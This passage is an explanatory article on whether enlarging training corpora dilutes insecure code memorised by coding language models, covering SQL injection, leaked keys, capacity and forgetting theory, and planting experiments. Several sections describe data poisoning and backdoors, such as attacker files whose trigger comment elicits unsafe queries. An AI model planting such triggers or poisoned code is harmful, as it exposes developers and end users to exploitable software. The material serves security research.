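# Whether more training data dilutes the insecure code that language models have memorised

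## The dilution argument and what "memorised insecure code" can mean

Language models learn to write code from existing code, most of it public. Some of that code is insecure, meaning that it runs but contains a weakness an attacker could exploit. Models trained on it write insecure code too, and researchers disagree about whether a larger training corpus (the text a model learns from) makes this better or worse.

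One view is that the problem shrinks on its own as the corpus grows, because a bad example that appears once among billions of harmless ones should have less and less effect on the model. The opposing view is that models memorise some rare examples regardless of the rest of the corpus, and that a lot of insecure code was never rare. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "memorised" to mean three different things.

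### How a model learns to suggest code

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It processes text as tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when the model makes mistakes on real text during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of coding models, treats this next-token prediction as the most basic training task.

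The usual measure of error at each position is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The error is about 0.1 if p was 0.9, and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. A gradient step makes small changes to all the weights at once to lower the error over a batch of text. The measure doesn't take security into account, so if the next token in a file introduces a vulnerability, the step makes the model more likely to produce that vulnerability.

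*Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter coding model from the software company JetBrains, trained on about 10.6 trillion tokens in 323,459 gradient steps. A full batch held about 33.6 million tokens, so a 400-token file would make up about 1/84,000 of it. The common "Chinchilla-optimal" yardstick is about 20 tokens per parameter, or 240 billion tokens for this model. JetBrains used roughly 44 times as many.

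All of this is pretraining, the first and longest stage. Post-training is a smaller round of training that shapes how the model answers. After pretraining Mellum 2, JetBrains trained it on sample conversations and coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check. Developers can also use post-training to steer a model away from insecure code. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) mentions popular tools whose makers ask people to rate the security of the output, then train the model on those ratings. Post-training may therefore change the code a model writes even if its pretraining corpus stays the same, which makes it harder to compare two finished models.

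The model suggests code using the same prediction. It takes the text before the programmer's cursor, picks a probable next token, appends it and predicts again. Because the cursor is often in the middle of a file, developers also train models on fill-in-the-middle. They cut a document into three pieces and have the model predict the middle one from the other two. Newer tools accept requests in plain language or, as agents, carry out long tasks on their own. *Generative AI in Software Development*, a survey by eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large border and justice databases, describes the move from autocomplete to agents.

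### Two pieces of insecure code

Many programs look things up in a database by sending it a query in the language SQL. One way to find a customer, in Python, is to paste whatever name the user typed straight into the query:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

A user who types `' OR '1'='1` in place of a name turns the condition into one that is true of every row, and the database hands over every customer. This is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness. The parameterised version sends the query and the name separately, so the database never reads the name as part of a command:

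```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

Programmers have written the first version many times, with different tables and variables and in different languages. TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing*, a column by a technology chief at the security-testing firm Veracode, discusses the same two techniques and points out that developers rarely tell the model which one they want.

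The second example is of the opposite sort. Imagine that one small company's public repository contains this line:

```python
client = StockClient(site="harbour-lane", key="hk-7Qz0vB41xRtm9Lw")
```

The string after `key=` works as a password to the company's stock system, and anyone who reads the file can use it. The line is invented, but real ones are common. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, reports a search of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Ayrey, in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, counts 221,303 working credentials in public datasets on the hosting site Hugging Face.

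Each particular string is rare, but the habit of writing a key into the source code ("hard-coding" it) is common. Leon began his search because models had told developers to hard-code their keys. A model that retained none of those 12,000 strings could still give that advice.

### The four premises

Dilution is the weakening of an example's effect when other data comes in and the number of copies of the example stays fixed. Forgetting is the loss, during later training, of what a model had learned from an earlier example. The dilution argument uses both, and it needs four premises:

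1. Harmful examples are rare in the training data.
2. Added data brings few more of them.
3. Later updates to the weights overwrite earlier ones.
4. What the model does not retain, it does not suggest.

If all four hold, a developer can make a model's code safer simply by training on more.

The idea's clearest supporters work on privacy and copyright. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, advise developers to dilute sensitive text by enlarging the corpus, and to place it early in training. Premise 2 holds by design in their experiments, because they plant the same texts in a smaller and a larger corpus. Their advice about order relies on premise 3. But they plant texts such as book passages, biographies, chats and test questions in a corpus of English. Applying their advice to insecure code assumes that the code behaves like those texts, which is true only sometimes.

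People who study the security of generated code mostly reject premises 1 and 2. In *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) partly blame open-source repositories that contain known vulnerabilities and largely do not enforce secure practice. eu-LISA suspects the same cause for insecure suggestions from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and adds that models retain old code after good practice has changed. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) says that a larger corpus makes a model more fluent but also exposes it to vulnerable ways of writing code. These claims are all compatible with premises 3 and 4.

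Research on data poisoning concerns a different case, in which an attacker plants files in public repositories in the hope that a future model will train on them. These files are few, so premise 1 is true of them, and nobody expects ordinary new data to contain more. The dispute is over premise 3, whether a large amount of clean text removes the effect of a few planted files.

Premise 2 deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The first version of The Stack, an open collection of source code, had 6 terabytes. The full corpus behind Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* exceeds 110 terabytes, from 224 million repositories, before the removal of near-duplicates. Its makers call The Stack v3 the largest and most up-to-date open dataset of source code (*Fresh Data for Coding Models*). But the new code comes from GitHub, as much of the old code did. Models also write a growing part of the code in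 any new crawl, so, as Ji and colleagues warn, the code they suggest now is likely to become training data for later models.

Premise 3 also has a practical problem, because it assumes that a model trains on a bad file once and then only on other data. JetBrains trained Mellum 2 on its raw code three times, the third time in the final phase of pretraining, when code made up 59% of the mixture (against 23% in the first phase). Any memorised code that had been overwritten between passes was therefore in the training data again near the end.

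### Three meanings of "memorised"

Someone who says that a model has memorised insecure code may mean that it can reproduce a specific training sequence word for word, usually when given the beginning. Researchers call this verbatim memorisation. To test for it, a researcher can type `client = StockClient(site="harbour-lane", key="` and see whether the model completes it with the company's real key. Wei and colleagues use tests of this kind, among others, and compare a fixed number of generated tokens with the true continuation.

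Or the speaker may mean a behaviour tied to a cue. Suppose an attacker publishes fifty files that all carry the odd comment `# style: meridian` and all build their queries by concatenating strings. A model trained on them might write unsafe queries only in files that contain that comment. This is a backdoor, and the comment is its trigger. The model can have this backdoor even if it cannot recite any of the fifty files. *Security of LLM-generated Code* cites a published case in which a backdoored completion tool suggests encrypting data in ECB mode, which turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext and so reveals where blocks repeat.

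Most complaints about generated code concern a third thing, an insecure pattern, which is a way of writing code that recurs in many files with different wording but the same weakness. The concatenated query is one example. *Broken by Default* (2026) describes another, C code that requests memory without first checking whether the size calculation has overflowed (grown too large for its variable and wrapped round to a small number). C code on the internet overwhelmingly lacks this check, and the paper's explanation is that models have learned the omission as correct practice. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) likewise describes models reproducing common insecure patterns from their training data.

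"Memorised" is an odd word for the last case, because a model that writes a concatenated query may have generalised from thousands of files, much as it learned to write a loop. This makes premise 4 ambiguous. A model can retain none of the insecure files in its corpus, in the sense that it can't recite any of them, and still write the pattern they share.

### Count, share and share in context

It helps to distinguish three quantities. The count is the number of times an example or pattern occurs in the training data. The share is the count divided by the size of the corpus. The share in context is the fraction of the training passages resembling a given prompt that continue with insecure code.

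Suppose a corpus contains one million files. Ten thousand of them build a database query from user input, 4,000 by concatenation and 6,000 with parameters. The corpus could then grow by nine million files in any of three ways.

| Corpus | Count of concatenated queries | Share | Share in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original million files | 4,000 | 0.4% | 40% |
| Plus nine million files of the same mixture | 40,000 | 0.4% | 40% |
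| Plus nine million files with no database queries | 4,000 | 0.04% | 40% |
| Plus nine million files, of which 90,000 contain parameterised queries and none concatenated ones | 4,000 | 0.04% | 4% |

Adding more of the same mixture raises the number of insecure files tenfold but leaves their share unchanged. In general, if n of the N files in a corpus are insecure, k times as much of the same mixture contains kn insecure files out of kN, and the share is still n/N. Adding nine million unrelated files does lower the overall share, but it doesn't help a programmer who is halfway through a database query, because the share among passages that look like the prompt stays the same. Only the addition in the last row changes that share, and it does so because the new data is different; the increase in volume is incidental.

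Share in context matters because of how training scores predictions. Suppose that a fraction q of the passages resembling a prompt continue insecurely, and that the model gives the insecure continuation probability p. Its average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p equals q. If 40% of those passages use the concatenated query, a model that fitted its data perfectly would therefore offer that query 40% of the time, whether it trained on one million files or ten million. In this idealised case, a tool that always shows the single most probable continuation would never show the insecure query at 40% and would always show it at 51%. Real models fit imperfectly, and post-training pulls them away from these proportions, but pretraining pushes towards them.

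The warehouse key, by contrast, occurs once, so its share of the corpus is one in a million, and any of the three additions cuts that to one in ten million. Its share in context stays at 100%, because only one passage in the corpus begins with that context and it continues with the key. The same goes for the fifty files with the `meridian` comment. Whether a model retains a context that appears once, or fifty times, among ten million files depends on the model's capacity and on forgetting, so it can't be worked out from these shares alone. More data of the same mixture also brings in other companies' keys. Each key then makes up a smaller share of the corpus, but the corpus contains about ten times as many keys.

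Data cleaning changes some of these numbers more than others. *UltraData-Code* (2026) lists near-deduplication and the removal of sensitive content among the usual steps in preparing a code corpus. For The Stack v3, Hugging Face groups files whose sets of five-token runs overlap by at least 70%, and keeps one file per group in the version meant for training. If thirty people had copied the warehouse script, its count would drop from thirty to one. But four thousand concatenated queries in four thousand otherwise different programs would all remain.

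### What would support the argument, and what would refute it

For an exact snippet, a fair test fixes the model's size and the number of times the snippet appears in the training data, and varies only the amount of other text. If the dilution argument is right, word-for-word reproduction should fall as the corpus grows, towards the rate of a model that never saw the snippet. That baseline is needed because some continuations are easy to guess. If reproduction doesn't fall, the argument is wrong for snippets. A failure to reproduce the snippet doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised it, since another prompt might have worked. Wei and colleagues describe their basic tests as giving only a lower bound on what a model has memorised.

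A commercial model may also fail to output a key because the key was missing from its training data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a published training recipe, drops whole repositories that contain server-side secrets such as cloud keys, and blanks out the client-side keys common in mobile and web projects. A model trained on that data may never leak the warehouse key, but this would not be evidence for or against dilution.

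Backdoors have to be measured differently, by how many planted files it takes to make the trigger work and whether that number rises with the amount of clean data. Growth in proportion to the corpus would support dilution, while a constant number would refute it, because attacking a larger corpus would then be no harder. Tests need to include the trigger, since a backdoored model can behave well without it.

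The dilution argument would gain support for insecure patterns if models trained on more code of the same mixture wrote fewer concatenated queries on the same prompts, with filtering and post-training unchanged. If the rate stays the same as the corpus grows, the argument fails for patterns, even if it holds for passwords. If the rate falls only when somebody adds safe queries or removes unsafe ones, that would show that the composition of the data matters, which hardly anyone disputes, but would not support the claim that volume alone is enough. Successive commercial models are poor evidence either way, because their makers change the corpus, filtering, model size and post-training all at once.

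## Theory: limited capacity, overwriting, and why rare examples can survive

A model of a given size has a fixed number of weights and can store only so much, so the more text it is trained on, the less room there is for any one file. This is the simplest theoretical reason to expect dilution. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store.

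### Measuring storage by compression

Their method uses the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives a text the probability p, a technique known as arithmetic coding can write the text down in about −log₂ p bits. A text that the model expects therefore takes little space, and a surprising one takes a lot. But a model can also shorten a text it has never seen, simply because it knows English or Python. Morris and colleagues therefore bring in a second model as a reference for general knowledge of the language. For real text, they use one trained on much more data. They then count only the bits that the first model saves beyond the reference:

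unintended memorisation = log₂ (p under the trained model ÷ p under the reference model), or zero if the reference does better

They treat the rest of what the model knows as generalisation.

A reference model may predict the format of the warehouse key, `hk-7Qz0vB41xRtm9Lw`, but each of the 15 characters after the hyphen could be any of 62 letters and digits. Encoding them with that model takes about 6 bits per character, or 89 bits in all. If the trained model gives the right string a probability of one half, encoding it takes 1 bit, so the unintended memorisation is 88 bits. For the concatenated database query, the difference is close to zero, because the reference model was trained on thousands of such queries and predicts the next one about as well as the trained model does. By this definition, an insecure pattern counts as generalisation, so a cap on unintended memorisation does not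 limit the learning of such patterns.

Morris and colleagues measured the cap by training small models, of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random data, which offers no patterns to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information, or 11 per token. The models memorised small datasets completely, but on larger ones the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

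Past that point, the amount stored per example must fall, because more examples share a fixed total. A model with one million parameters has room for 3.6 million bits, or about 5,100 of the random sequences. If it trains on 51,000 of them, it can keep on average only 70 of each sequence's 704 bits. On real web text without duplicates, the total itself fell once the datasets were large enough. Morris and colleagues think the models were replacing details of single texts with knowledge they could reuse. When given the start of a text, models trained on the largest datasets completed training texts hardly more often than texts outside the training data. The dilution argument predicts this result for exact snippets.

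### Why the average proves little

The case for dilution looks even stronger at commercial scale. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token. If a model spread that capacity evenly across its training data, it would retain nothing recognisable from any file.

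But a model need not spread its storage evenly, so it can have room for a great many secrets even if it remembers almost nothing on average. Suppose that an unusual snippet of 100 tokens takes 200 bits to store. (This figure is an assumption; random characters would need more and boilerplate less.) The same 28.8 billion bits could then hold 144 million such snippets, or about a thousandth of the corpus. At 100 bits each, the 221,303 working credentials that Ayrey counted in public datasets would take up less than a thousandth of the capacity.

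The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact number of bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses random labels instead of random sequences and finds 0.78 bits per parameter, which would still leave space for 31 million snippets. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.0 to 3.4 bits for adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished model.

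Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier researchers underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly and tuned too little. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, repeating each as many as 40,000 times, and found that the number of facts a model could hold grew exponentially with its width. This does not by itself overturn the estimate of a few bits per parameter, because their headline comparison leaves out the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each vocabulary entry. In their set-up this table grew along with the number of facts, so the total parameter count did not stay small.

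Which texts take up the capacity matters more. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model past its capacity on English text and found that it typically memorised the texts with the rarest words most. One sequence of Japanese words had the highest rarity score in the dataset and the third-highest memorisation, and the model could recite all of it from a single token. The dataset contained no duplicates, so repetition within it can't be the reason. This counts against the idea that the rarest material disappears first. A random key is unusual in much the same way as a line of Japanese in an English corpus.

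The text experiment by Morris and colleagues also differs greatly from ordinary pretraining. If it kept the schedule of their random-sequence runs, a million steps of 2,048 sequences, the model saw each of its 65,536 texts about 31,000 times. Models need repetition to store what they are trained on. Basareh and colleagues cite earlier measurements by Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that models stored 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when they saw each fact 100 times. A model trained on a file once or three times may fail to store it even with plenty of spare capacity.

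### How weight decay erases old updates

The premise that later updates overwrite earlier ones has some mathematics behind it too. Most developers train with an algorithm such as AdamW, which does two things at every step. It shrinks all the weights by a tiny fraction, and then it adds an update computed from recent batches:

new weights = (1 − learning rate × decay) × old weights − learning rate × update

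The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Weight decay is a separate setting that sets how strongly they shrink. Every update becomes part of the old weights at the next step and shrinks with them from then on. If the learning rate at step i is ηᵢ and the decay setting is λ, the part of an update from step s that remains at step T is the product

(1 − ηₛ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηₛ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

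With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies what remains of an earlier update by 0.99997. Half of the update is gone after about 23,000 steps, and roughly 5% remains after 100,000 (0.99997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e⁻³). In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) prove that, in general, at most a fraction ε remains after log(1/ε) ÷ (weight decay × average learning rate) steps. At these settings, reaching 1% takes about 154,000 steps.

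Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, so what a model learns late is overwritten more slowly. At a tenth of the rate, the same 100,000 steps would leave 74% of an update in place. A file seen near the end of pretraining therefore has a much better chance of staying memorised than one seen at the start. JetBrains put the largest proportion of code into the final phase of Mellum 2's pretraining.

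The product describes only the direct trace of an update in the weights. An early update also affects training indirectly, by altering the weights from which the algorithm computes every later update. A product near zero therefore doesn't prove that the model has forgotten anything. Bordt and colleagues tested the connection by taking a model that had seen certain test questions 144 times, continuing its training under four settings of weight decay, and tracking how quickly its advantage on those questions faded. Stronger decay made the advantage fade faster, and under all four settings it faded faster than the product shrank. They therefore treat the product as a cautious upper limit on what a model retains. By this measure, the open model OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Meta's Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These estimates are extrapolated from a model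 with 124 million parameters, and the Llama figure also assumes a decay setting of 0.1.

Bordt and colleagues also observed forgetting without weight decay, so weight decay isn't its only cause. They warn that random strings may behave differently from test questions, which is a serious limitation for anyone studying leaked keys.

A more basic problem for insecure patterns is that new code keeps renewing them. Weight decay shrinks everything a model has learned, including grammar and loops, but models still write grammatical sentences because new text renews that learning. If concatenated queries appear in one batch out of every 1,000, the most recent update that favoured them always keeps at least 97% of its strength at the settings above. Overwriting can remove something that has stopped appearing in the data, which fits the warehouse key far better than a common insecure pattern.

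### Why an accurate model may need its rare examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that a learner often can't drop its rare examples without losing accuracy. The argument is about classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes, such as photographs into birds and buses. Each class is a mixture of a few common subpopulations and a long tail of rare ones, such as an unusual bird species seen from an odd angle. A dataset will contain many subpopulations that appear exactly once.

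Some of these single examples come from subpopulations that make up about 1/n of the data distribution. Memorising them helps because the classifier will meet similar examples in use. Others are outliers that will almost never recur. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds. A learner that ignores both will make errors on the rare subpopulations, and long-tailed data contains enough of these for the errors to matter. The best policy is therefore to fit all the single examples, including the useless ones.

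Feldman turns this into a bound:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples the learner gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once in the data. If α stands for the unknown frequency, then

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] ÷ E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Feldman calculates how much accuracy a learner loses by not fitting rare examples. The calculation uses 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and each one that the learner fails to fit lowers accuracy by about 0.47/n, where n is the number of examples. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate, which is about 15% with ten classes.

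The same reasoning applies to mislabelled examples, including insecure code. Suppose only one file in a corpus uses an obscure payment library, and its author switched off the check on the server's identity. A model that learns from this file can help the next person who needs the library, but it will probably switch off the check too, because it has no second file to compare. If thousands of parameterised queries surround a single concatenated one, however, the model can infer the right answer from the others, and Feldman notes that memorising the exception may even do harm. The theory is therefore somewhat reassuring about rare mistakes in common tasks, but very little about mistakes in rare tasks, and a query style that 40% of programmers use can hardly be called a rare mistake.

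A larger corpus of the same kind still has a tail of rare examples. It may contain a second and a third file for the payment library, but it will also contain new libraries that appear only once.

The argument assumes that the learner can't work out an example's label from the rest of the data, that the label it sees is more likely to be right than any other, and that fitting one example improves predictions for others in the same subpopulation. If few subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n, τ is negligible and the argument no longer shows that memorising helps. The bound also concerns labels, so it doesn't show that a language model must store text word for word, though Feldman mentions later work that proves something close to that for certain kinds of data. Finally, the argument describes the most accurate learner possible, and a real network with limited storage may not resemble it.

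Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory on image collections in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Feldman reports that removing the memorised examples from training lowered accuracy significantly, and that in many cases one unusual training image helped with one similar test image. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples also help a model combine features in new ways. A more sceptical survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that the formal results may not carry over to typical datasets, and that memorising can make a model worse when errors are common, which they are in public code.

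### Why unrelated data leaves the database query alone

For common patterns, a shorter argument works without assuming a long tail. As explained earlier, a model's average loss L(p) on the choice between the two query styles is lowest when p, the probability it gives to concatenation, equals q, the share in context. The slope of the loss curve is (p − q) ÷ (p(1 − p)). It is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so training moves p towards q, where the slope is zero. If such choices make up a fraction w of the whole corpus, they contribute w × L(p) to the total loss. Adding unrelated data makes w smaller but leaves the minimum of w × L(p) at p = q.

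In the earlier example, adding nine million files without queries cut concatenated queries to a tenth of their previous share of the training data. If the model's suggestions fell in proportion, it would concatenate 4% of the time instead of 40%. But its average loss on each query would be 1.31 at p = 0.04, against 0.67 at p = 0.4, so training would push the rate back up towards 40%.

Query files are ten times rarer in the larger corpus, so they contribute a tenth as much to the average training step. One pass over that corpus also takes ten times as many steps, and the model still trains on the same 10,000 query files.

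### When a rare context is not worth the space

That derivation assumes a model with enough capacity to treat every context separately. Real models may lack that capacity, and Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) show in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that the derivation can then fail badly. They mixed invented biographies into web text and varied the biographies' share. Models with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographies when the share was between 10% and 25%, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. More training barely helped. At a share of 20%, a 70-million-parameter model trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still memorised almost nothing about them.

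Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, with each unit of capacity going wherever it reduces the total loss most. If the biographies are a small enough part of the mixture, every unit reduces the loss more on web text, so the biographies get no capacity. This is the strongest theoretical support for dilution. However, the share of the mixture that the biographies need is lower for larger models, so a developer who enlarges the model along with the corpus may undo the effect.

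The same reasoning suggests that a model short of space would lose secrets long before it lost patterns. Storing the warehouse key takes about 89 bits and reduces the loss by about 89 bits per pass over the data, or one bit for each bit stored. Correcting the model's preference between the two query styles from 4% to 40% saves about 0.9 bits on each of 10,000 queries, or about 9,200 bits per pass. If storing that preference takes 100 bits, which is a guess, the saving is 92 bits for each bit stored.

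Limited capacity can also keep a model from learning general patterns. Gu and colleagues saw the same sudden threshold when they replaced the biographies with exercises in calculating the slope of a line, which is a general skill. But a model with no capacity to spare for database code wouldn't write good parameterised queries either, so losing insecure patterns this way wouldn't be an improvement in security.

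### A law about poison that measures something else

In one theoretical result, harm does depend on the poison's share of the training data. For *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with a controlled fraction ε of poisoned tokens. The poison was conversations in which a trigger, one odd character repeated ten times, led to gibberish or to an answer in French. They then measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so higher means worse prediction) on clean text. Compared with a clean model, perplexity rose by roughly C × εᵃ, where the exponent a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained.

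If an attacker's files stay the same while the corpus grows tenfold, ε falls to about a tenth, and by this law the damage shrinks by a factor of 10ᵃ. Halder and colleagues say that very small values of ε still need study, and a realistic attack on a huge corpus would involve such values.

The damage here is to general quality. Clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so a model could predict it well and still respond to the trigger every time. Halder and colleagues state that they don't measure whether the backdoor works. Research on that question, some of which they cite, suggests a nearly constant number of poisoned documents may be enough. Perplexity would also hardly change if a model began writing queries differently. Suppose one token in 100,000 determines which of the two query styles is used, and poisoning raises the model's rate of insecure choices from 40% to 90%. The loss at that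 token rises by 0.75, but perplexity over the whole text rises by less than a thousandth of one percent.

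## Experiments that plant text in corpora of different sizes

Wei and colleagues built a family of models called Hubble to test dilution directly. They planted the same texts the same number of times in training corpora of two sizes.

### What Hubble found about corpus size

The core of Hubble is eight models, one for every combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two corpora (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two conditions. The "standard" models were trained on ordinary English web text. The "perturbed" models were trained on the same text in nearly the same order, with planted passages inserted between documents. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each planted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, to separate the effect of repetition from how easy the text was to guess. They also deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the planted material, so that extra copies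 would not distort these counts.

The planted copies totalled 79.9 million tokens, which is 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one. The larger corpus contains the smaller one. Each training batch held an average of 17 planted texts in the shorter training run and 3.4 in the longer one.

At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion. This held on nearly all tasks, in all three areas the planted texts covered: copyrighted passages, private information and leaked test questions. The result is good evidence that dilution reduces memorisation of exact text. But two corpus sizes can't show whether memorisation would fall to zero in a corpus thirty times larger or level off above zero. They are also too few to establish Wei and colleagues' conclusion that the risk depends on a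 text's frequency relative to the corpus.

The number of copies needed also depended on the task. In the 100-billion-token models:

- One copy was enough to raise accuracy on three of the planted test sets (trivia questions and two tests of common sense).
- With four copies, the larger model gave planted Wikipedia passages a measurably higher probability. Models also began to prefer the planted wording of a sentence to a paraphrase of it.
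- With 16 copies, the larger model began to reproduce Wikipedia passages word for word. An attacker who knew the rest of a planted biography could recover a missing detail from it almost every time.
- With 64 copies of a chat, the larger model could match a description of a speaker to the right username among ten in 34% of cases, against 10% by chance.

So a text can affect a model well before the model can recite it. For the 500-billion-token models, Wei and colleagues report how well an observer could tell planted texts from texts they had left out, using the model's loss alone. The score is the probability that a random planted text has a lower loss than a random left-out text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

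| Copies | Book passages, 1B | Book passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B | Test questions, 1B | Test questions, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

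The scores in the top row are effectively noise. The standard 8-billion-parameter model, which never trained on any of these texts, scored between 0.46 and 0.55 on the same comparisons. A file that occurs once in 500 billion tokens therefore leaves little that this test can detect, as the dilution argument predicts for the warehouse key.

The results in the columns are less reassuring. Making the model about seven times larger increased memorisation roughly as much as quadrupling the number of copies. On book passages, the larger model scored as high after 16 copies as the smaller one did after 64. On biographies the two scores were close (0.90 and 0.93), and on test questions the larger model was ahead.

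### When the model grows along with the corpus

Bordt and colleagues used smaller models but more sizes. They took questions from seven multiple-choice tests, planted some of them between 4 and 144 times in educational web text, and kept 10,000 others out. They then trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch and measured how much more accurately each model answered the planted questions than the ones they had kept out.

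When they changed one thing at a time, the advantage grew with model size and shrank with more data, as one would expect. On a fixed corpus of 7 billion tokens, four copies gave the smallest model an advantage of 5 percentage points and the largest an advantage of 20. In a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies gave an advantage of 18 points at twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. At fifteen times that amount, the advantage was within the margin of error.

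But developers who enlarge the corpus usually enlarge the model too. Bordt and colleagues also tested enlarging both together, at the Chinchilla-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows the advantage on planted questions, in percentage points.

| Model | Training tokens (billions) | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 2.5 | 6 | 15 | 38 | 54 |
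| 350M | 7 | 11 | 25 | 44 | 51 |
| 774M | 15.5 | 16 | 32 | 44 | 47 |
| 1.6B | 32 | 16 | 30 | 40 | 43 |

The corpus grew sixfold between the first row and the third, so each planted question's share of it fell to a sixth. Yet the advantage from four copies rose from 6 points to 16. Every model in the last column answered about 96% of the planted questions correctly, so the advantage shrinks there only because larger models do better on questions they haven't seen, not because of dilution.

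This is a serious problem for the simple version of the argument, that models memorise less insecure code whenever its share of the corpus shrinks. Dilution seems to require the corpus to grow faster than the model.

### How much clean text it takes to forget

To see why the effect fades, Bordt and colleagues planted the questions during only one stretch of training. The 124-million-parameter model first trained on 2.5 billion tokens of clean text, its Chinchilla-optimal amount. The next 2.5 billion tokens contained all the planted copies, and the text after that was clean again. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the planted questions still gave an advantage at every number of copies. After 12.5 billion, five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, even the questions with 144 copies gave none.

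"Forgotten" here means that the model answered the planted questions no better than the others. Traces of the planted questions may have remained in the weights.

Forgetting also depended on the clean text being new. In a variant of the experiment, the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens in the later part of training, and the forgetting levelled off before it was complete. This matters for code because developers often train on the same code several times. Repeating a corpus increases the number of training tokens, but it may erase old examples much less than the same number of new tokens would.

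Bordt and colleagues then checked the result on a much larger model, a partly trained version of OLMo-7B. They trained it on the questions from four tests, four times each, and its accuracy on them rose by 17 points on average. They then resumed normal training for 25,000 steps, 13% of what remained, and 87% of the gain disappeared. Accuracy returned to its earlier level on two of the tests and stayed about 2 points higher on the other two.

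OLMo-1B forgot faster than the larger model. When Bordt and colleagues stretched OLMo-1B's forgetting curve by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the two models' parameter counts, it lined up well with the larger model's curve. So a model with about six times as many parameters needed about six times as much clean text to forget the same thing. This also explains the table above, in which the data grew only in step with the parameters.

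Dilution is therefore best measured in tokens per parameter, and a corpus large enough to dilute a snippet for one model can be too small for another. Commercial models differ enormously on this measure. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter model, 210 for the 70-billion-parameter model and only 37 for the 405-billion-parameter model. The threshold for forgetting a text that appears 144 times, five times Chinchilla-optimal, is 100 tokens per parameter. If that result carries over to this scale, the smallest model trained long enough to forget almost anything it saw early on, while the largest never reached the threshold. A text with fewer copies should fade sooner.

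### When the model sees an example

Forgetting takes time, so it matters when an example appears in training. For Hubble's timing runs, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and confined the planted texts to one half or one quarter of the run.

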